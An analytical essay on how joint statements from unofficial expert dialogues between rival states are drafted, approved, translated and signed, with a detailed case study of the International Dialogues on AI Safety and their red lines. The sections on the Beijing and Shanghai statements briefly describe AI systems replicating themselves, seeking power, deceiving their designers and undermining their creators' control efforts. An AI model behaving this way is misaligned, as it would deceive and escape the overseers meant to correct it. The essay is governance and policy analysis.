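# Who writes the joint statements of expert workshops between adversaries

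## What a joint statement is and how one gets written

A joint statement is a text that the participants in a meeting endorse together, by signing it or by declaring a consensus. Unofficial meetings between experts from rival states often end with one. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War issued joint statements on nuclear weapons, and since 2023 Chinese and Western scientists have issued them on artificial intelligence at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Although a statement can read as if the whole group wrote it, somebody has to write the first version, decide which changes go in and declare the text final. This job is called holding the pen. It may fall to the participants, to the convener (the person or organisation that calls the meeting, usually pays for it and chooses the invitees) or to the facilitator, who runs the discussion.

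### Unofficial talks and the demand for a text

Track I diplomacy consists of official talks, mostly between governments. In Track II, influential people from rival states or groups meet without speaking for their governments. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (Jones, 2015) lists academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and staff of non-governmental organisations among the participants. Track 1.5 falls between the two, but its definition varies. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) uses the term for dialogues that officials attend in a quasi-official capacity. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) also applies it to private intermediaries who act with officials' authority.

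A problem-solving workshop is a small, private, facilitated Track II meeting where adversaries analyse their conflict together instead of bargaining over it. Fisher and colleagues put the typical group at 15 to 20 people. A workshop usually lasts three to seven days, according to Burgess and Burgess, often on a quiet university campus, and the same organisers tend to hold several a year. The facilitators are mostly academics who also practise mediation. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, stresses that the method works alongside official diplomacy and cannot replace it.

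*Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy* (Corinaldesi and Thakkar, 2021) describes an example from Peter Jones, who facilitated unofficial talks during the nuclear negotiations between the United States and Iran. The Iranians kept complaining that Americans did not respect Iran, while the Americans talked only about uranium enrichment. Jones asked the Iranians what they meant by respect. Their explanation took a day, and at its core was a deep-seated feeling that the West had never accepted the Islamic revolution and never would. People can say this in a closed room, but putting it in a public text under their own names would expose it to a different audience. Burgess and Burgess note that communities in conflict often regard their own peacemakers as traitors, and that many Track II processes stay quiet or even secret for this reason.

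The usual reason for asking such a meeting to produce a public text is that a workshop matters only if its ideas reach people outside it. Practitioners call this transfer. John Burton, the Australian diplomat who pioneered the method in the 1960s, designed it so that participants would reach a solution and relay it to decision makers. Rouhana complains that most later organisers left their goals vague. Burgess and Burgess describe three routes for transfer, none of which requires a joint text: participants write and speak to their own publics, advise official negotiators, or become negotiators themselves.

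Some of the demand probably comes from funders. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for philanthropists, advises them to examine how ideas reach policymakers and to avoid dialogues with no link to the policy process. A private briefing would pass that test, but a published statement is much easier to show a donor. The purpose of the meeting matters too. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 dialogue projects funded by the United States Institute of Peace. Over 30 percent aimed to produce proposals that official negotiators could adopt, and more than half aimed to improve relationships between the participants. A text is a natural product of the first kind of project but an extra in the second, where drafting it may bring back the bargaining that the workshop was meant to avoid.

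### Kinds of output

A meeting can produce much less than a signed statement, or no text at all, in which case nobody is answerable for any wording. Participants may still talk about it afterwards, within whatever confidentiality rule they accepted. The best known is the Chatham House Rule, named after a London policy institute. The wording Chatham House publishes lets participants use the information they receive, but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else present. Organisers who want a stricter rule can put a meeting "off the record" instead.

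A private memorandum goes to officials on one side or both. Unless it leaks, its writers answer only to those officials.

A readout is a short published account that attributes no view to any named person. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published one after a closed-door workshop in Singapore on 3 December 2024. It co-hosted the workshop with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body concerned with AI testing, and over 20 researchers and professionals from more than six countries attended. Concordia AI (2024) invoked the Chatham House Rule and cautioned that participants shared some of the views in the readout but should not be assumed to have endorsed all of them.

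The summary's wording only sometimes shows which views were common. "The participants" recognised an urgent need for a shared understanding of AI capabilities and risks, and "some participants" wanted early warning systems. Most of the other sentences are not attributed to anyone. The judgement that formal testing standards "may be premature at this stage" appears as fact, as does the claim that perceptions of AI risk around the world are "fundamentally compatible". Twenty people may have held these opinions, or two, or only the drafter, whom the summary does not name. The hosts are answerable for the wording because their disclaimer releases everyone else. A participant whose employer dislikes a line can truthfully say that he or she never endorsed it.

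A chair's summary carries only the chair's name. The chair issues it on his or her sole responsibility, and it binds no participant. It may still commit participants a little more than a readout does if the chair sets out what each side argued and the sides are small enough for outsiders to guess who was speaking. Two similar terms in United Nations practice have different meanings. *Chair's text*, a glossary entry on InforMEA, the UN portal for environmental treaties, defines the term as a proposal by the presiding officer to help a meeting reach consensus, so participants have not yet agreed to it. InforMEA's *Chair's compilation* describes a document that only lays out the proposals delegations have made.

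Only the participants named on the byline of a co-authored paper are responsible for it, and each is responsible for all of it. If they come from both sides, each has to defend at home some sentences that an adversary wrote.

A signed statement commits people the most. A signatory is anyone the text names as endorsing it, whether or not they attended the meeting. Each signatory answers for the whole statement, including the parts they did not help write. A declared consensus followed by a list of delegates commits people almost as much, because readers will assume that everyone on the list agreed.

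### From the decision to publish to the last objection

The convener usually decides first whether there will be a joint statement, and then whether to tell people about it before they accept the invitation. Participants in the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, which began in 2019, can know to expect a text because Beijing Review's *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy* (2023) describes how a consensus agreement is drafted at the end of each session for agencies on both sides. Advance notice is fairer to the invitees, but it also gives them a reason to spend the meeting positioning themselves for the text.

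The decision can change over the life of a series. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, convenes an economic dialogue with Chinese partners, a series that has run since 2010. Its web page for the series, *U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue*, links to consensus agreements from March 2012 to January 2019. From July 2019 the entries instead mention meeting notes for the two governments, at first labelled "internal", and the entries for July 2025 and April 2026 mention no text. The Committee gives no reason for the change. It still describes participants as writing notes or a consensus document after every session, so recent notes may well exist.

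The pen-holder chooses what the text is about by writing the first draft. After that, someone has to object to get a point removed or argue to get one added. Governments know this, and *Texts*, Allan and Chasek's study of documents at environmental negotiations, describes long disputes over whose version should be the starting point. Sometimes the parties give up on each other's drafts and ask the chair for a "zero draft". Unofficial meetings seldom leave a record of this stage. The National Committee credits the texts of its economic dialogue to "the expert participants", which doesn't show how many people wrote them.

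The drafting group is usually smaller than the meeting, and the pen-holder decides how many people from each side join it, whether the convener's staff take part, and which language it works in. Being in the group matters partly because outsiders may not be able to follow the draft. Allan and Chasek recount that during the talks on the Paris climate agreement, negotiators typed "####" wherever they had not settled whether countries would undertake commitments, contributions, actions or plans, and only the people present understood the sign. A mediator can also do without a drafting group. At Camp David in 1978, the American side kept a single draft and revised it after each party's criticism, a method known as the one-text procedure.

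Before the draft circulates, someone has to decide who will see it, for how long, and whether they will see each other's comments. Sending it only to the heads of the two delegations is quick, but the other participants then learn what they have agreed to from the published version. Official negotiators often email drafts to a restricted list to keep sensitive proposals off public websites, and Allan and Chasek warn that researchers generally get only the first and final versions. For an unofficial workshop, even the first version is rarely made public, which is a large part of why it is so hard to establish who wrote these texts.

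When objections arrive, the pen-holder chooses how much of the disagreement readers will see. Official drafters put disputed words in square brackets. The draft article on global temperature that went into the final round in Paris contained six bracketed versions of the limit, among them "below 1.5 °C" and "well below 2 °C", with no indication of which countries wanted which. The brackets have to be removed before publication. The pen-holder can then delete the sentence, soften it with a phrase such as "as appropriate", or attribute it to one side. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) says that, in the view of the Chinese participants, China's export controls on rare earths are a reciprocal measure, so the American delegates could let the sentence stand without agreeing with it.

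### Consent

At the consent stage the pen-holder chooses what counts as a yes. Three rules are common, and they treat a dissenter very differently.

Under unanimity, everyone has to agree before the text can appear. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026) uses the phrase "All participants agreed". A single dissenter can block the text or extract a change, so the text tends towards wording that nobody minds. Dissenting is socially uncomfortable because one person holds up a room full of colleagues, perhaps on the last afternoon. The pen-holder can make it more or less uncomfortable by asking for objections in public or in private.

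With opt-in signature, the statement carries the names of only those participants who choose to sign. Dissenters can stay off the list but can't veto the text. This allows sharper wording, because the pen-holder needs to satisfy only the people whose signatures are essential, and those people gain leverage over the draft. Declining may still hurt a participant, because outsiders who know who attended can work out who didn't sign, but can't tell whether that person refused on principle, was forbidden by an employer, or missed an email.

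Diplomats use the term "silence procedure" when a text is approved unless someone objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted such a procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall. The United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out how it works. The Assembly's president sends the draft to all member states with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If nobody objects, a second letter confirms adoption. One email from a country against the draft is enough to stop its adoption (Global Policy Forum, 2020). The president then announces that the silence "has been broken" and may send the draft back for consultations, after which a revised version can go through another round.

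A silence procedure formally gives a dissenter the same veto as unanimity, but the dissenter has to object in writing before the deadline, and anyone who never opened the message counts as agreeing. A professor on a plane lacks the staff and home government that an ambassador can consult within the UN's 72 hours. Under the UN procedure, a state that did not co-sponsor the draft can also dissent more mildly by letting the text pass and then circulating an explanation of its position. A workshop convener can adopt the deadline without these safeguards. An objection might then remove only the objector's name, and anyone who stayed silent would be listed as a signatory.

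A convener can also publish its own account of a meeting instead of a joint statement, so that the other participants don't have to approve the text. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2023) did this after a dialogue between American and Chinese participants. It states in a footnote that its report reflects only its authors' notes and observations and "is not a consensus document".

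### Signature, translation and release

Signing a joint statement involves deciding which names to print and what to print beside them. Under the Chatham House Rule even attendance is confidential, so each signatory who attended has to agree to be identified. The digital economy dialogue was off the record, but the October 2025 agreement lists both delegations by name and job title. Xu Lin, who led the Chinese delegation, chairs the China-U.S. Green Fund, and Stephen Orlins, on the American list, is president of the National Committee. Their organisations convened the meeting. The document does not identify its drafters, but the conveners were clearly in a position to shape the text as participants too.

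When a statement is translated, someone has to decide which version counts. The same agreement warns that the Chinese word 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security", and that it does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". A translator who picks one English word therefore settles a point of substance, possibly after everyone has consented. The pen-holder can declare one language definitive, as Chatham House does with the English text of its Rule, or have participants approve both versions. The General Assembly's silence procedure normally requires a draft in all official languages from the day the letter goes out, so that nobody consents to one version and later discovers a different one.

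When a statement is released, the pen-holder still decides who reads it first, when the public gets it, and whether it can change in the meantime. Founders Pledge recommends keeping governments informed so that unofficial talks do not interfere with official ones, which is a reason to show officials the statement before the press sees it. But delaying release also leaves time for changes that the delegates may not have approved. The digital economy delegates met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, and their consensus agreement mentions a deal over TikTok that came "following the Dialogue". Somebody therefore added to the text after the meeting had ended, and it is unclear from the document whether the delegates approved the addition.

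## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track II meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Four professors convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings up to June 2026, and each ended with a joint statement.

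In *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the first meeting. The two then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted the series since and was a project of FAR.AI until the second half of 2024. In *Our mission*, the Safe AI Forum describes its purpose as driving "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks". The convener therefore has its own goal, which a strongly worded statement advances.

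| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Subject | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI in general | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines, a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Artificial general intelligence | Five red lines, registration, market access tied to global standards, a third of AI research spending for safety |
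| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, international research funds |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, systems that are safe by design |
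| London (Royal Society) | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release, access controls, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

Most of these dates and hosts come from FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The page's date for the Oxford meeting, 31 October 2023, is the day the statement came out. CHAI's press release from that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the meeting "earlier this month".

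### The Beijing red lines and what became of them

A red line, in these statements, is a behaviour or capability that the signatories want no AI system to have. At Oxford they asked for red lines without naming any. They also wanted governments to be able to shut down at once any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Five months later IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave a list:

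- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
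- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The line on power seeking covers a system's actions, so nobody can detect a breach until the system has acted. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover capabilities, which a developer can at least try to test for in advance. The list sets no thresholds for "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which probably made it easier to sign but makes it harder to enforce. The signatories acknowledged the gap by asking for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

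They also set out how enforcement might work. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit finding that its regulations met the standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at future dialogues.

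The Venice meeting, six months after Beijing, added no red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" and concedes that the world needs more scientific consensus on risks and red lines. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be near a red line. Before deploying a model above specified capability thresholds, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. The signatories dropped the earlier demand that a third of research spending go to safety. They called instead for international research funds, separate from developers' own safety budgets, that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. They set no numerical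 target for either.

The Shanghai meeting returned to the Beijing red line on deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to FAR.AI's summary, they presented several examples and case studies, and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Beijing line rules out systems that can consistently mislead people, which takes more than a set of examples to show, and FAR.AI does not say in its summary that the line has been crossed. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. This is wrong, because the Oxford signatories had already written in 2023 that these systems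 needed sufficient human control.

The London statement doesn't use the phrase "red line". The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. The signatories are mainly worried about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI. They want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a "legal compact". The statement keeps weapons and cyberattacks from the Beijing list but drops replication, power seeking and deception. It reduces loss of control to a mention near the end, as one of the risks ahead.

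The London signatories also wrote that some frontier systems can now execute offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. This is close to a capability that the Beijing signatories had said no system should have. The London group didn't say that anyone had crossed a line. They recommended giving vetted defenders early access to such models and checking the identity of other users, which amounts to managing the capability instead of forbidding it. They didn't explain the change. The Beijing line may have become awkward to defend, or access controls may have been the natural remedy once the subject was misuse by people.

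The London text names the United States and China as countries with a particular responsibility to coordinate, but the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts name neither.

### Who held the pen

No available account identifies who drafted the statements. In CHAI's release, the Oxford attendees "produce" a joint statement. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing meeting, the first day's discussion "culminate[s]" in one. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* says the first half of the Venice event focused on "developing the statement". Tsinghua's account of London is the most specific. It says the scientists and governance experts "drafted and signed" the text over three days, but not how many of them wrote it. The four founders' quotes in these announcements discuss the risks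 of AI and the value of cooperation, but not how the statements were written.

The schedule is better evidence. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day presenting research agendas and discussing possible regulation, and on the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The published statement is about 600 words long and exists in two languages. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. If each of them had commented on the draft for ten minutes, the comments alone would have taken four hours. It seems very likely that somebody arrived with a draft or at least an outline, or that a small group wrote most of the text on the first evening.

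Much of the content also came from the Oxford statement, including registration, developers' duty to prove safety, and the one-third demand. A drafter who started from that text would mainly have needed to write the five lines and the passage on market access.

The text may also have changed after the officials saw it. FAR.AI dates its announcement 17 March, six days after the meeting closed, and the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* reported that the group issued the statement "in the days after the meeting". The officials may have seen the final wording, an earlier version, or just the list. It is unclear who could still ask for changes during those six days.

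The London meeting had more time, but its statement was harder to write. The statement is about 1,500 words long and contains empirical claims that somebody had to check, for example that AI systems now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Work like this is usually done before or after a meeting. One opportunity came in March 2026, when Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI and discussed AI safety with Yao, its dean, though Tsinghua's report of the visit doesn't mention a draft. There was also time afterwards, because Tsinghua's news report with the text is dated 27 May, more than five weeks after the meeting. The claim that participants drafted the statement in three days may well be true, but it doesn't rule out a first version by a convener or later edits.

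Spelling gives a small clue about who edited the statements. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts use American spellings such as "behavior" and "programs". The London text has "defence" and "programmes", and the published quotation from Shanghai has "emphasise". Somebody clearly edited each text for consistency, and the editor or style guide seems to have changed between 2024 and 2025.

Preparing a draft is ordinary, and the American mediators at Camp David did it too. Whoever wrote the draft would still have had the usual advantage of writing first.

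### The Chinese and English versions

Tsinghua calls the English text of the London statement the original and the Chinese text the official translation. So Chinese signatories who relied on the Chinese version endorsed a translator's wording, which differs from the English in important places.

The clearest example is the definition of "non-state actors", the people the London statement is directed against. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend and are able to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and profit. A private hacking firm under contract to an intelligence service is arguably a non-governmental entity, so the English definition could cover it, but the Chinese definition excludes it because it has a government's authorisation.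 The two versions therefore differ on whether states are responsible for such groups, which is a sensitive question between Washington and Beijing.

The English and Chinese versions of the statement also end with different numbers. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. This is probably a mistake, and an easy one to make because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million.

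In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese version they believe that it will. This difference is harder to dismiss, because many scientists would sign the first version and refuse to sign the second.

The organisers also present the texts differently to the two audiences. Concordia AI noticed that the Chinese title of the Beijing statement translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which omits the red lines. FAR.AI's page for the Shanghai statement displays an English warning about systems that undermine human control next to a Chinese line about ensuring alignment and human control for the sake of human wellbeing. The choice of highlights affects what a hurried reader takes away, though it is not a difference in the statements themselves.

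None of the published accounts shows whether participants approved both versions.

### Hosts among the signatories

Staff of the convening organisations sign these statements alongside the scientists. Heide, who was also the press contact, signed at Oxford, as did Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. Both signed again in Beijing, along with the chairman, founding chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of AI, the Chinese host. FAR.AI's page lists 33 signatories of the Venice statement. Not counting the founders, six of them came from the organisations behind the meeting. Four worked for the Safe AI Forum, and the other two were Gleave and the president of the Berggruen Institute.

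This means that the conveners took part as authors of record, not just as neutral hosts, but it doesn't prove that their staff wrote anything. Two of the four Safe AI Forum signatories in Venice were policy researchers, who would be natural drafters, but no source credits them with drafting.

The signatory lists are a bit unreliable. For Oxford, CHAI's release names 19 signatories, without McGurk, while FAR.AI's page marks 20, including him. For Beijing, FAR.AI marks 25 and Concordia AI gives 24. Concordia AI also mentions UK government officials among the Beijing signatories, but FAR.AI's page doesn't identify any signatory as one. McGurk may have added his name late, or someone may have labelled the page carelessly.

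Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day with a group of policymakers. The scientists presented them with a statement they had already developed, and Robinson signed it. She may have asked for changes first, but she can't have taken part in the discussions that produced the text.

The opposite seems to have happened in Shanghai. FAR.AI names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including two researchers from his laboratory but not Zhou himself. That list survives in an unofficial copy of the IDAIS website, which also leaves out two people whom FAR.AI marks as Venice signatories, so his absence may be a mistake. If the list is accurate, the head of a host institution attended but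 did not sign, and readers cannot tell why.

Some signatories limit what their names commit them to. The Oxford list gives a job title for everyone except Karine Perset, whom FAR.AI's page identifies as an official of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. FAR.AI's page lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, without an affiliation. Leaving out the employer lets a person sign without appearing to commit the institution, though readers who know the field will still recognise the connection.

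### A guide by the future organiser

On 31 October 2023, the day the Oxford statement came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such meetings. Heide and the other two authors drew on histories of the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists, handbooks for Track II talks and their own judgement. They admitted they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues in particular.

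They recommended that organisers consider publishing a "readout", by which they meant any public text after the meeting, including one with policies that the participants support. Their main argument was that a public text creates common knowledge. If Chinese and American developers each believe that the other side doesn't care about safety, both may avoid costly precautions because they expect no reciprocation. Unlike a private memorandum to one government, a public text lets each side see that experts on the other side are worried too, and know that the other side has seen the text. They also thought that a text could point funders and researchers to useful next steps, including questions on which the participants had reached no consensus.

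IDAIS followed the first part of this advice more than the last. The full texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London contain almost nothing about what the participants disagreed on, apart from the Venice line about needing more consensus on red lines. For example, a reader learns that 24 people agreed on five red lines, but not whether they rejected a sixth.

Guest and colleagues also wanted participants to have a sense of "co-creating". Organisers could bring specific proposals, but individual participants should be able to meaningfully shape the results. Organisers can still prepare a draft, provided that participants can really change it. There is no way to check whether IDAIS participants could, because nobody has published successive drafts.

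The guide warns that some observers might regard a meeting between American and Chinese participants as improper contact with an adversary, which could hurt the participants' careers or credibility. Officials might also think the participants were conducting foreign policy without authority. Guest and colleagues suggested inviting people from other countries as well, and making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves. They left open whether organisers should name the participants. Secrecy protects people, but anonymous texts attract less attention, so one compromise was to name only those who would benefit from publicity. The long signatory lists suggest that IDAIS strongly favoured publicity. Newspapers report the statements because of the famous names, and Hinton or Bengio can survive some criticism at home more easily than a PhD student on the same list.

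Guest and colleagues advised against spending much time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, because people tend to think about national security in terms of winners and losers. The London meeting was still largely about cyberattacks, but the signatories wrote about attacks by non-state actors. This allowed both sides to treat the threat as shared and to leave aside what their own governments do. It also explains why the definition of a non-state actor matters so much.

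### Did the conveners shape the demands?

The guide can be used to test this, because it lists policies that Heide and his co-authors thought worth discussing at such a meeting. The list overlaps heavily with the Oxford statement. The guide lists licences for the most powerful training runs, and the statement includes mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold. The guide also lists safety evaluations before deployment, and the Oxford signatories wanted developers to convince regulators before deployment that their systems would not cross red lines. Tracking large clusters of AI chips in the guide corresponds to monitoring large data centres in the statement. Both documents also include independent audits, risk assessments by developers and better records of AI incidents.

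Guest and colleagues didn't invent these policies, although at first it looks as if a convener wrote his own programme into a joint text. They took the main plan from two papers by leading figures in AI governance, and the measures for developers from a survey of 51 experts. Each of the five most popular measures, which included third-party audits and risk assessments before deployment, had 98 percent agreement. All but one of the 50 measures had majority support. Almost any group of Western AI governance experts would have produced a similar list in October 2023, whoever drafted it.

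The survey seems to have covered only experts in the West, and Guest and colleagues said a dialogue should find out whether Chinese experts agreed. They also repeated the survey's caution that its abstract wording may have inflated the agreement. Abstract wording could do the same in a joint statement whose key terms are "unduly" and "substantially".

The one-third demand is not in the guide's list, but it is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper published the same month with all four IDAIS founders among its authors. The paper also calls on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The match suggests that the number reached the Oxford statement through the founders and their circle, and was not worked out by the participants at Ditchley Park. The meeting and the paper were so close in time that it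 is hard to tell which text was the source for the other.

This demand is also the best evidence that the statements went further than some signatories would have gone alone. Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the one-third demand at Oxford and again in Beijing. Shortly after the Beijing meeting, he said at a public discussion that at least 10 or 15 percent of AI research spending should go to safety. Concordia AI noted that Ya-Qin Zhang's public call was also for less than a third. Neither man contradicted the statement, since someone who wants 15 percent may be glad to sign a demand for a higher figure. But they evidently accepted a figure that someone else preferred.

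People who sign the same consensus text can hold quite different views. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed in Beijing. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposes "rethinking" the red lines and adding some for humans, and he asks whether human control is itself bringing catastrophe.

The rival explanation, that like-minded people would have agreed anyway, therefore accounts for most of the content, though it explains the general demands better than the specific number. But it doesn't rule out the conveners' influence, because they chose the like-minded people. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to invite participants who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively. This is sensible advice for a productive meeting, but it also excludes most potential dissenters before drafting begins. FAR.AI's page marks eleven people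 as signatories of all three statements from 2023 and 2024. Seven of the eleven are organisers: the four founders, Heide, McGurk and Gleave.

The signatories weren't all people already known to be concerned about frontier risks. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang of ByteDance signed in Beijing, although Concordia AI knew of no earlier major concern about these risks from either. It also pointed out that the statement didn't commit their companies to anything. The meeting may have persuaded them, or they may have signed because it required little of them.

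### Have governments taken up the red lines?

The strongest claims about the statements' influence come from participants. FAR.AI wrote that the Chinese officials who saw the Beijing proposal "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name the officials. This is weak evidence, because officials usually express enthusiasm to visiting Nobel and Turing laureates. Ya-Qin Zhang said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. He is in a position to know, but he is also a founder of the series, and he did not name any policy.

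It is easier to show that signatories had access to officials than that they influenced them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese government officials. Concordia AI follows Chinese AI policy closely but is not a complete outsider, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI has also published Tse's speech to the AI Seoul Summit, in which he called for an international consensus on red lines.

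There is also some evidence that signatories carried the message home, as workshop organisers hope they will. Within about two weeks of the Beijing meeting, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who is influential in Chinese policy circles, called publicly for international "bottom lines" on AI safety. Zhang HongJiang told the China Development Forum, a high-level event attended by Chinese officials, that AI must not cross certain red lines. Concordia AI judged these to be probably the strongest public statements either had made on safety. The meeting may have changed their minds or made it easier to say what they already thought. At the same forum, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, warned that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced no new official position.

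By 2026 the language of Chinese leaders had moved closer to that of the scientists. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for early warning and emergency response systems. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) included the aim that AI "always remains under human control". The Venice signatories had asked for early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness, so there may be a link.

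The link is weak, though. Neither passage refers to IDAIS. Early warning and emergency response are ordinary terms in government disaster planning, and human control is a broad aim that many people could have suggested. MIRI itself traces China's willingness to engage on global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. Ya-Qin Zhang and FAR.AI offer no better evidence, such as a regulation that cites one of the statements, an official's account of how the ministry used one, or an official document that includes a distinctive feature like the five lines or the one-third rule.

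The phrase "red lines" isn't a reliable trace either. In Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*, a South China Morning Post report from the Boao Forum, Chinese government advisers ask the state to set red lines for AI. Their concerns are lost jobs and data security, which none of the five Beijing red lines deals with.

Outside China, the evidence suggests the opposite, if anything. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six months of consultations before an international session on AI governance in 2026. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first.

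The clearest successor to the Beijing list is a civil society appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Advocates of such an agreement cite the IDAIS statements as a sign of growing consensus, but the call and the dialogues involve some of the same people. Bengio and Hinton signed the call, and CHAI, which Russell founded and which was a partner in the Oxford meeting, helped to organise it. Because of this overlap, the call shows that the idea spread well beyond the dialogues but does not independently confirm it. The request to governments also suggests that they had not yet adopted the red lines.

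## The Singapore Consensus: a long text edited by its organisers

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a research agenda, dozens of pages long, that describes the technical problems scientists would have to solve to make AI systems safe. It came out of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff that Singapore's government convened on 26 April 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised edition in July. Unlike the IDAIS statements, the Consensus has no signatories. It lists people as "contributors", which commits them to much less than signing would.

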